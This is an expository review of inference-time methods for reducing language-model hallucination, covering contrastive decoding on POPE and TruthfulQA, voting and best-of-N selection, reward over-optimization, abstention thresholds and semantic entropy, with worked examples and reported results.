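*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested whether contrastive decoding improves scores for the reason its designers gave, using models that take both images and text. For these models, contrastive methods subtract a prediction based on a damaged input, such as a noisy copy of the image. The damaged input should make the model guess, so the subtraction should remove objects that the model mentions only because it expects to see them.

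Much of the evidence for these methods came from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a chair in the picture. The correct answer to half of them is "yes". On one part of POPE, the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions with greedy decoding. With noisy images it answered "yes" to 28.2%, so subtracting the noisy-image prediction made "yes" more likely. This raised the share of "yes" answers to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%.

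On another part of the test, the model already said "yes" too often, in 54.0% of its answers. The same method raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The contrast had moved answers toward "yes" whether or not the object was there.

Yin and colleagues confirmed this with two sham methods, neither of which could improve the model's visual perception. One added an instruction to answer "yes" if possible, and the other returned "yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities. On the first part of POPE, a larger LLaVA model scored 86.7% with greedy decoding, 89.2% with the image contrast, 90.2% with the sham instruction and 90.0% with the sham rule.

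The plausibility threshold produced a second apparent gain in studies that used random sampling. Suppose the correct answer is "no", and a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. A threshold of 0.1 removes any answer less than a tenth as probable as the top one, which here means any answer below 9.12%. This removes "yes", so the model always answers "no", just as it would with greedy decoding.

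Yin and colleagues tested the threshold without contrast on questions where the smaller LLaVA model was less biased towards "no". On two of the three sets, the threshold alone came within 0.1 points of the full method. On the easiest set, it accounted for only 1.6 of the 2.8 points gained. Their claim that the threshold explains nearly all of the improvement is therefore somewhat too strong.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a simpler control in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by one fixed amount for all 9,000 questions. The best fixed shift reached 86.86% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods. The model's hidden states contained information about whether the object was present, but the damaged-input predictions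 also contained most of it, so subtracting those predictions largely canceled it out.

They also had models describe images freely. With LLaVA, 57.4% of sampled captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. The rate was 57.2% with the image contrast and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Replacing the contrast with random noise of a similar size lowered it to 51.4%. Greedy decoding also had the lowest error rate on the two newer models they tested.

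These results do not prove that DoLa's gains were spurious, since DoLa subtracts predictions from an early layer rather than predictions based on a damaged image. But text-only methods use the same kind of subtraction, and a model's tendency to refuse can affect its TruthfulQA score in the way that its tendency to say "yes" affects its POPE score.

### Weaknesses in TruthfulQA

The answer options in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions can reveal which one is correct. If the options were "Seattle", "the city of Seattle" and "Olympia", and only one could be right, you could rule out the first two without seeing the question because they mean the same thing. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions.

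The benchmark's creators replied with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which describes a version with one true and one false option per question. They found that models performed similarly on the old and new versions, and nearly all did slightly better on the new one. If models had been exploiting the extra options, they should have done worse without them. The creators also point out that the original MC1 score is based on the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model all the options. Most decoding papers score MC1 this way, so tricks that rely on comparing options probably had little effect on their results.

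The new version has weaknesses too. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on half of the answer pairs, without the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) classified 68.9% of answers correctly using only six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Negation was the most useful clue, and according to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

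Correct answers are often negative or hedged, partly because the questions ask about misconceptions and "No" is often the right reply. A decoding method could therefore raise its MC1 score by making such wording more probable, without getting any better at separating true answers from false ones. Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the same six features do barely better than chance.

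HaluEval QA is worse in this respect. Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, so the six features separate them with an AUC of 0.973. Sun's adapter was trained on 512 examples from this dataset. If that training contrasted the two kinds of answer, the adapter may have learned to favor short answers instead of true ones, and its results would be a poor test of what a learned adapter can do.

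### What still speaks for the methods

Sun does not dispute that token-level methods helped older base models. Sakai and colleagues repeated DoLa's multiple-choice test on LLaMA-7B in 2026 and found a larger gain than the original paper had reported. The disagreement is about newer models. The official DoLa code did not support Llama 3, so Sun had to write a new version, and a mistake in it could have hidden a benefit.

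Two other papers make this explanation less likely, because they also report results for DoLa on newer models alongside tests of their own methods. The table shows their TruthfulQA results beside those of Sun and of Sakai and colleagues. Scores are comparable within a row but not between measures.

| Paper and model | Measure | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakai and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | MC1 | 25.3% | 34.6% |
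| Sakai and colleagues, LLaMA-65B | MC1 | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues, Mistral-7B (base) | MC1 | 30.8% | 35.1% |
| Li, You and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | MC1 | 33.5% | 33.7% |
| Li, You and colleagues, LLaMA3-8B | MC1 | 39.7% | 38.4% |
| Ryu and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Truthful × informative | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Ryu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Truthful × informative | 44.4% | 39.3% |
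| Ryu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Truthful × informative | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Sun, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Truthful and informative | 59.0% | 58.0% |

Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa helped all three base models they tested, but only one of the four instruction-tuned models. Li, You and colleagues found that DoLa lowered LLaMA3-8B's scores on all the other benchmarks they tried.

Papers from 2026 still report gains, but their comparisons are weaker than Sun's. Sakai and colleagues' main results use only base models and multiple-choice scoring, so they cannot show whether the model would write more truthful answers. Li, You and colleagues raised LLaMA3-8B's MC1 by two points with DeLask, but did not compare it with self-critique or chain of thought. They also give the starting score as 39.7% in one table and 27.7% in another, probably a misprint.

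Ryu and colleagues make the strongest case. They tested DESCAPE on three instruction-tuned models and compared it with beam search and Self-Refine, a self-critique method. DESCAPE beat greedy decoding on the product of truthfulness and informativeness by 4.1 points with Llama, 1.8 with Mistral and 2.5 with Qwen. It beat beam search by 3.6, 0.8 and 0.7 points, respectively. The main results do not include confidence intervals or a comparison with other temperatures.

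All of these gains are smaller than the 4.8 points that Sun could reliably detect, but they may still be real. If two methods differed as often as the adapter and greedy decoding did, reliably detecting a two-point gain would take about 3,800 questions, more than four times as many as TruthfulQA contains.

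## Sampling several answers and choosing one

A system can have the model write several complete answers and return one of them, instead of correcting a single answer as the model writes it. The returned answer is true only if at least one sample is correct and the system picks a correct one. Coverage is the chance that at least one sample is correct. The selector is the vote, score or classifier that chooses the answer.

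### Coverage and selection

If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, coverage after $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In the Washington example $p$ is 0.4, so five samples include Olympia with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. A selector that recognized the right answer whenever it appeared would raise accuracy from 40% to 92%. A majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer, gains almost nothing. These figures assume that ties go to a random winner:

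| Samples | Olympia is among them | Olympia wins the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 41% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4% |

Five votes help slightly because they cut Tacoma's chance of winning from 15% to 8%. With more votes, Seattle wins more and more often because it leads Olympia by five points, so voting ends up giving the same wrong answer as greedy decoding.

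Coverage becomes the harder part when the correct answer is improbable. An answer with a probability of 0.5% is missing from 128 samples more than half of the time, so 128 failures do not prove that a model lacks a fact. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this on Natural Questions in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a reward for correct answers. The models then correctly answered 6–13% of the questions that they had got wrong in all 128 earlier samples, although the training questions were about other facts.

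### Voting on short answers

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples answers at a temperature above 0, ignores any reasoning that leads up to them, and picks the one with the highest count:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \, n(y)$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of samples that give the answer $y$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the classic result on grade-school mathematics, in which taking 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The correct answer can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

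Voting can be much more accurate when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which voting is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if each gives a different one. These figures are consistent with drawing nine responses per vote from a pool of 20, eight of them correct.

Accuracy rises with more samples only where the correct answer is also the most probable one, although the guide claims it always rises. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) defines a backfire as lower expected accuracy with 64 votes than with one, as happens in the Washington example. With small models, voting backfired on most hard science problems. Neither agreement among a few samples nor token entropy identified those problems in advance.

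*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports earlier work showing that accuracy on a mix of easy and hard questions can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 85% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 40% of the time on the hard half. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample and 64.5% with five, because accuracy on the easy questions rises more than accuracy on the hard ones falls. With many more samples, the average falls towards 50%, because the majority answer is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

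One refinement weights each vote by the model's confidence in that answer. Olympia would then win if the model's average confidence were at least 13% higher for its Olympia answers than for its Seattle answers. This can't help when the model is confident in a misconception.

Voting has done little to improve accuracy on closed-book questions. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 answers without reasoning from their three models before the additional training. On TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA (a set with many obscure subjects), the most frequent answer was only marginally more accurate than the one from greedy decoding. Varying the number of votes from 8 to 64 made no meaningful difference. When a model gives short answers without reasoning, the most frequent one is usually the same as the greedy answer. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer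 Reasoning* (2025) reports a somewhat larger effect on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.1% as the number of samples increased.

### Choosing the most typical answer

Voting requires answers that match exactly. Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces exact matches with a measure of similarity, and returns the sample that is most similar to the others on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

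The name comes from decision theory, where the risk of a choice is its expected loss. Here the loss is dissimilarity. In the earlier example of differently phrased answers, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.35, "The capital is Olympia" 0.28 and "Olympia" 0.22. Suppose the similarity is 1 between identical answers, 0.8 between the two that name Olympia, and 0 otherwise. Over many samples, "Seattle" scores 0.35 and "The capital is Olympia" scores 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.22, or about 0.46, so the method returns the right answer, while a vote over exact strings would return "Seattle".

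The answer chosen depends on what the similarity score measures. Two biographies that differ only in a birth date are nearly identical by most measures, so similarity gives little basis for choosing the one with the right date. The method also returns the chosen sample whole, including any false claims in it.

### Agreement claim by claim

For long texts, it therefore makes more sense to judge each claim separately. *DECK* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which splits a response into single factual claims and measures the fraction of other samples that contain or imply each one. A system can then drop claims with little support. Matching claims is difficult when texts paraphrase and reorder them, and using a second language model to do it can take hundreds of calls per text.

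Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, found a cheaper way, which relies on the fact that assistants tend to phrase their answers to the same prompt alike:

1. Sample five biographies of a person at a temperature of 0.9.
2. Align them word by word with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences, and mark the stretches that all five share.
3. Have a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, group the passages between those stretches by meaning.
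4. Keep every passage that appears in at least a set share of the biographies.
5. Join these passages and have the second model repair the grammar, or decline to answer if only fragments are left.

They tested this on 100 people. The results below are for Qwen2.5-72B, with facts counted per biography:

| Method | FActScore | True facts | False facts | Share answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
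| Greedy | 67.7 | 18.8 | 8.6 | 97% |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 69.6 | 19.5 | 8.0 | 96% |
| Passages in at least 2 of 5 texts | 71.5 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| Passages in at least 3 of 5 texts | 79.5 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% |

Requiring three of five texts to agree removed about two thirds of the false facts and only 7% of the true ones. The looser rule added true facts because it can combine details from different samples. Minimum Bayes risk, which can't combine details, barely improved on greedy decoding.

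Some of the improvement comes from declining to write about obscure people. Where the stricter rule led the model to decline, the original biographies had an average FActScore of only 20. If those biographies were about as long as the others, leaving them out would alone have lowered the average number of false facts from 8.5 to roughly 6.5, so the filtering accounts for most of the drop. With Llama-3.3-70B, which already declined often, the stricter rule cut false facts from 6.3 to 1.8 but lowered the share of requests answered from 62% to 43%.

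In one of their examples, five biographies of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko gave five different birth dates, all wrong. A filter based on agreement easily removes these. Four of the five also said he came up through Spartak Moscow's youth system. This is false too, but a claim that most of the biographies share can pass even the stricter rule. *DECK* calls such errors entrenched, and common misconceptions are the typical example.

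### Correct answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Every method so far selects answers that resemble the other samples. Best-of-N sampling instead draws $N$ answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score, so it can choose an answer that appeared only once. The scorer may be a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences, for example) or a probe on the hidden states.

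Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such a probe to ask whether models contain more facts than their output probabilities suggest. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a given question and scoring method,

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

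A model knows a fact perfectly if $K$ is 1. This definition doesn't depend on which answer a decoding rule returns, and it lets us compare scores based on output probabilities with scores based on hidden states.

The study covered about 1,700 closed-book questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which are hard to guess and have a single right answer. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at a temperature of 1. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers added the reference answer if the model had not produced it.

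Three scores based on output probabilities were tested. Two were the probability of the whole answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was the probability the model gave to the token "True" when shown a proposed answer and asked if it was correct. It did best in every setting, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

The probe was a linear classifier applied to the model's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labeled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, mostly ones the model could answer, and used about 200 more questions to choose the layer. Each training pair consisted of a correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature.

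One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked three of them correctly, the "True" score five, and the probe all eight.

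Across the three models, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. It measured more for every model and type of question, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. This share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required the true answer to have a probability below 1% and excluded questions where another wording of it had appeared.

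A probe might do this by recognizing the sort of answer a model is likely to give. But the correct answers in its training data were all greedy answers, so a probe that relied on this would have given a lower score to an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples. Grading errors are a more serious concern, because a single wrong label can change whether a model counts as knowing a fact perfectly, so the researchers checked the grader against human judgments.

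Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's hidden states may also be accessible with the right prompt. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so their data can't rule this out. Ranking answers is also easier than recalling them, since the probe receives the complete answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a harder test that supplies only the first token of the correct answer, so the model has to produce the rest. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand.

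### How much choosing by probe gained

Gekhman and colleagues then used the probe as a selector. This table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each method chose from the 1,000 samples:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
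| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with a probe raised accuracy 2.5 percentage points above greedy decoding, a relative gain of 12%. When the researchers added the correct answer to each set of samples that lacked it, accuracy rose another 8.3 points, or 40% of the greedy score. No selection method can obtain this second gain from the original samples, because they did not include the correct answers that produced it.

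The last row is the coverage of 1,000 samples. On average, the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked a correct one for only 23.7%. Selection lost about 21 percentage points even with a trained probe. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct samples were lucky guesses. If a model generates hundreds of names for someone's spouse, one may be right even when the model has no information that favors it.

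Gemma had the widest gap between the probe and the output probabilities, yet gained least from choosing by probe. This is possible because $K$ counts all pairs, while selection depends only on which answer ranks first. If a probe moves a correct answer from twentieth place to second, $K$ can rise a lot, but the chosen answer is still wrong.

An average gain can also include losses on some questions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts rescues, where another method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one, and regressions, where it replaces a correct majority answer with a wrong one. The probe's 1.7-point lead over the vote in the table is its rescue rate minus its regression rate, and both rates could be much larger. In tests with three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, questions with no correct answer among the samples also limited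 what selection could achieve.

### When a better score means a worse answer

Best-of-N selects the answer with the highest score, but real scorers rate some answers too highly. Drawing more samples can therefore make the selected answer worse, which would not happen with a perfect scorer.

Suppose that the model in the Washington example also answers Walla Walla once in 1,000 samples, and answers Tacoma that much less often. The scorer correctly ranks Olympia above Seattle and Tacoma but mistakenly ranks Walla Walla above all three. It misjudges only one answer in a thousand, so it would look excellent in a test on ordinary samples. Best-of-N returns Olympia 92% of the time with five samples and 98% with 20. That falls to 37% with 1,000 samples and less than 1% with 5,000, because by then Walla Walla has almost certainly come up. Researchers call this problem over-optimization or reward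 hacking, and training a model against a flawed scorer can cause it too.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the harm grows with $N$. They compare the expected quality of the chosen answer with that of a better way of answering the same prompt. If quality lies between 0 and 1, then, leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

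$\varepsilon$ is the scorer's typical error (its root mean squared error) on answers that the model normally gives. $C$ measures how rarely the model gives the better answers. When the comparison is with always answering Olympia, $C$ is 1/0.4, or 2.5. For a correct answer with a probability of 0.1%, $C$ would be 1,000. The bound applies once $N$ is somewhat larger than $C$.

As more answers are sampled, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to appear, while the second grows because the samples include more of the rare answers that the scorer rates incorrectly. Huang and colleagues also prove that the shortfall actually grows this way in some cases. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics with a publicly available reward model, accuracy under best-of-$N$ first rose with $N$ and then declined.

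Even with the ideal $N$, best-of-N is not always the best possible method. In the worst case, its shortfall is on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the theoretical optimum is on the order of $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a shortfall of 0.046 for best-of-N and 0.01 for the optimum. Huang and colleagues reach the optimum with a more elaborate method that accepts each answer with a probability that depends on its score. This limits how much a rare answer can gain from a high score, and the guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows.

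*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reassesses this result under different assumptions. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. The new paper measures success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the same model, and the scorer's error by how often it puts two typical answers in the wrong order. Developers usually train reward models on such comparisons, and best-of-N's choice depends only on how the scorer ranks the answers. Under these conditions, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is as good as any method that only samples and scores, apart from a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block also point out that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the elaborate alternative, or did as well with fewer samples.

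The disagreement matters less for factual questions. When an answer is either right or wrong, both analyses find that best-of-N is close to optimal if $N$ is well chosen. Both also find that too large an $N$ does harm. Choosing $N$ well requires questions with known answers, and Huang and colleagues warn that the right value may differ from one prompt to the next.

As a simple safeguard, Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of the samples instead of taking the single highest. If the system draws 1,000 samples in the Washington example and picks from the top 100, about one of those will be Walla Walla and the rest Olympia, so the answer is right about 99% of the time. Drawing 5,000 samples and picking from the top 500 gives the same accuracy.

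The right fraction depends on how common the correct answer is. If Olympia had a probability of only 1%, the top tenth would consist mostly of wrong answers, and a random pick from it would be right about 10% of the time. Narrowing the choice to the top hundredth would raise that to 90%, but it would also raise the chance of picking Walla Walla from 1% to 10%.

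## Withholding an answer when the model is unsure

Every selector described so far returns one of the samples, even when all of them are wrong. In selective answering, the system computes a confidence for the model's answer and abstains if the confidence is below a threshold. This can greatly lower the hallucination rate, but it doesn't produce any additional correct answers and usually withholds some correct ones.

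### The threshold rule

The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. If the answer is correct with probability $c$, the expected score for giving it is

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when the system's confidence $c$ is greater than the threshold $t$, so the system should answer only then. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 to 3 points and 0.9 to 9 points.

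In the Washington example with $t$ = 0.5, answering "Seattle" has an expected score of 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10, and answering "Olympia" has an expected score of −0.20, so the model abstains. This avoids the false answer, but the user still doesn't learn the capital. With $t$ = 0.4, the model would answer "Seattle". The rule also relies on accurate probabilities. A model that had learned the misconception and gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.90 would answer "Seattle" at any threshold below 0.90.

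### What abstaining costs

A hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, with 90% confidence on 400 of them, 60% on 300 and 20% on the other 300.

| Threshold | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 54% | 16% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
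| 0.75 | 40% | 36% | 4% | 90% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The highest threshold removes nine tenths of the wrong answers and two fifths of the correct ones. The model looks more reliable in the fifth column only because it doesn't answer the harder questions.

The trade-off is worse for real models whose confidence separates right from wrong answers less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Each model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct. Moon took the probability the model assigned to a "correct" verdict, rescaled it with labeled answers to match actual accuracy, and applied the threshold outside the model. The first row and last column of the table below are estimates based on the other reported figures.

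| Threshold | Answered | Correct among attempted | Wrong, share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 47% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | under 1% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the system withheld 83% of its answers, and 18% of those it gave were still wrong. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 47% to about 14%.

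### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report only accuracy, which falls with every increase in the threshold. Under this scoring, any answer with some chance of being right has a better expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination persists even though methods for reducing it exist.

Nine of ten benchmarks examined from popular leaderboards gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair one with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

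In a simple form of selective answering tested on SimpleQA, each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The hallucination rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
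| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With this change, all four models would score lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but higher on one that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Applying the same check to the Washington example, with two random samples, would cut the hallucination rate from 60% to 22.5% and accuracy from 40% to 16%.

In the 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed using the question itself to instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and to state the penalty for mistakes. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized mistakes. They suggested adding these instructions to existing benchmarks because separate hallucination tests have had little influence on leaderboards.

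Stating the rule can also change how models rank. Without a stated rule, o4-mini had higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Answering the questions it had skipped raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points, so abstaining had prevented few correct answers.

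Some developers have begun to report scores that penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in 2026, includes a "net score" that counts each wrong answer as −1. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than plain accuracy, but point out that it fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every use, even though a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how much weight an elevator can carry.

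### Objections to stated thresholds

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is unlike ordinary use. Their three categories also leave no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thinks the change could raise costs considerably and that frequent admissions of uncertainty could drive users away. If so, better benchmarks alone would not persuade companies to release models that abstain more.

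Models may also fail to follow the stated rule. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded even less to penalties. Abstention hardly changed when the stated penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, yet the models answered nearly every question, including those from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set on which they were often wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind".

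Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models they list. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. None of the ten scored above 0, because their stated confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, for example, averaged 89% and differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 points.

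A model may also abstain often without following the threshold. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the 12 small models' abstention rate rose from 20% to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than a percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it. Even when Moon showed models their own earlier answer and a stated probability that it was correct, the threshold barely affected whether they gave or withheld it.

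Abstention is still related to confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B received no threshold, yet it abstained more often on questions where its confidence was low, with a boundary near 39%. Models seem to have a default boundary that instructions don't reliably move. Applying the threshold in separate software avoids this problem. Training can also make a model abstain more, but again with a loss of correct answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues cut one model's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, while its correct ones fell from 67.5% to 48.0%.

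### Semantic entropy

An external threshold needs a good measure of confidence. The probability of an exact string is a poor one, because the same fact has many phrasings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which GPT-3.5 judged.
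3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If the probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, and abstain if it is too high.

For groups $c$ with probabilities $P(c)$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

In the earlier example with whole phrases, the entropy over the four strings is 1.34, using natural logarithms. Merging the two strings that name Olympia gives probabilities of 0.50 for Olympia, 0.35 for Seattle and 0.15 for Tacoma. The semantic entropy is then 1.00, and the maximum for three meanings is 1.10. A system that abstains above a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore withhold Olympia, which a vote by meaning would have returned. If all four strings had named Olympia, the entropy over strings would still be 1.34, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

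Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79. The average was 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.70 for the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The probes of Obeso and colleagues, described earlier, also use hidden states and have since outperformed semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues trained their classifier on only 400 examples per question set, which may partly explain the difference.

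Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the method treated them as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable.

For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the semantic entropies across each claim's questions. This average detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was true.

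### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling again reveals an error only if the answer changes. A model that says "Seattle" every time has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as a model that always says "Olympia". Even if it gives Seattle a probability of 0.90 and the other two cities 0.05 each, the semantic entropy is only 0.39, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the model would still give the false answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant for errors a model has learned from its training data.

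*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while errors that stayed the same remained as common or became more common. All four types of detector tested performed poorly on the consistent errors. Resampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

Different models often repeat different errors, so the same study added evidence from a second model's hidden states to its probe. This substantially improved error detection in three model families. The second model should help less when both models have learned the same popular misconception.

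### Thresholds with a guarantee

Answering only above a confidence of 0.75 ensures 75% accuracy if the confidence is calibrated, which it often isn't. Conformal methods avoid this requirement by setting the threshold from held-out questions with known answers. One version of conformal abstention works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable hallucination rate, $\alpha$.
2. Have the model answer $n$ held-out questions. Give each question a score equal to the model's confidence if the answer was wrong, and 0 if it was right.
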